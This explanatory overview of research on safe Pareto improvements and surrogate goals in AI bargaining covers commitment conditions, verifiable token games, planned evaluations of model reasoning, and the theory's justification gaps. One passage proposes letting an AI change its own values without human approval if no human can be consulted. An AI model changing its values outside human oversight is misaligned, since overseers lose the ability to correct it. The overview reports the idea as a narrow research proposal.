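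Participation independence holds automatically when agents commit simultaneously. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, it ensures that each agent prefers to take part, given the demands it expects. But everyone's demands could still be higher because agents expect a safeguard.

Foreknowledge independence would prevent this and ensure that adding the safeguard doesn't increase the risk of conflict with agents that won't use it, but it is a much more demanding condition. In Oesterheld's example, someone who plans to use a surrogate goal in 20 years makes many decisions differently in the meantime because of that plan, including how to train their AI systems. DiGiovanni regards it as an open question whether agents would insist on foreknowledge independence.

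A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, gives three reasons an agent might opt out: the incentive to make higher demands, the risk of signalling aggressiveness, and the SPI selection problem. It also examines when each obstacle can be overcome.

### Losing the option early

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

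Timing may also matter. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, it still has a reason to be careful, because it will care about the threats its demands provoke. If it fixes its demands first and then leaves a successor with a surrogate goal to face the threats, it has less reason to limit them. Other agents may therefore trust a surrogate goal only if the agent adopted it before making any other bargaining commitments.

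The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make mistakes like these. The tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer options, overlook an obviously useful safe Pareto improvement, or misunderstand the concept after reading a definition. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run such tests and which failures should count as clear mistakes.

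The evidence from this agenda is mostly informal so far. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material, though they could help with some tasks. Newer models may do better. DiGiovanni is unsure how well results from current models will carry over to future ones. He expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations.

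### The justification gap

Oesterheld sees a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare their new instructions with one default, in which the representatives play the original game. The new instructions are better than that default however the representatives play. But a player could also give a third set of instructions, and the comparison doesn't show that the new instructions are better than those.

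Suppose two countries are negotiating over territory. By default, each would tell its negotiator to do their best, and there would be a war if talks failed. Both countries would be better off if they replaced the war with a lottery. But one of them might do better still by telling its negotiator never to accept less than 80% of the territory. That country has no reason to prefer the lottery to these tougher instructions just because the lottery is better than the default.

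DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by allowing any program as the default. A country that wants to demand 80% can write a program that does so and then add a renegotiation clause. The clause improves on the tough program as well as the lenient one, so the country can be tough and still have a safeguard. The country still needs a reason to expect that adding the clause won't make its counterpart bargain harder, and the assumption about punishment is meant to provide it.

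### Commitments that others can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact. In one version, summarised in the agenda, the players agree to play a "token game" and decide in advance how each result will determine their actions in the original game.

For example, two countries could announce "fight" or "yield" in a token version of their dispute. If one announced "fight" and the other "yield", the first would get the territory. If both announced "fight", they would hold a lottery instead of going to war. Each could see afterwards whether the other had kept its word, without reading any code.

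This could suit agents whose inner workings are hard to inspect. But a country that lost the lottery might still be tempted to start a war, so being able to detect a broken promise would help only if something else, such as a court or a valuable reputation, gave the country a reason to keep its word.

### The guarantee that Clifton asked for

Clifton originally asked whether commitments to a bargaining protocol provide any guarantees, setting aside the equilibrium selection problem. The theorem he later proved with DiGiovanni and Macé addresses that problem by limiting the damage when agents choose incompatible demands. But it assumes that the agents already agree on the options and the payoffs, an agreement that his protocol was supposed to produce.

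An agent could combine the two ideas by using Clifton's protocol as its default program and adding a renegotiation clause in case the agents accept different bargaining solutions. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and demands 71.4 units, while B insists on the Nash solution and demands 40, their demands are incompatible, but the clause ensures that A still gets at least 60 units.

They could do better by following Armstrong's suggestion that each agent should get what the other considers its fair share, which would also give B 28.6 units. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because A might hope that B will settle for less.
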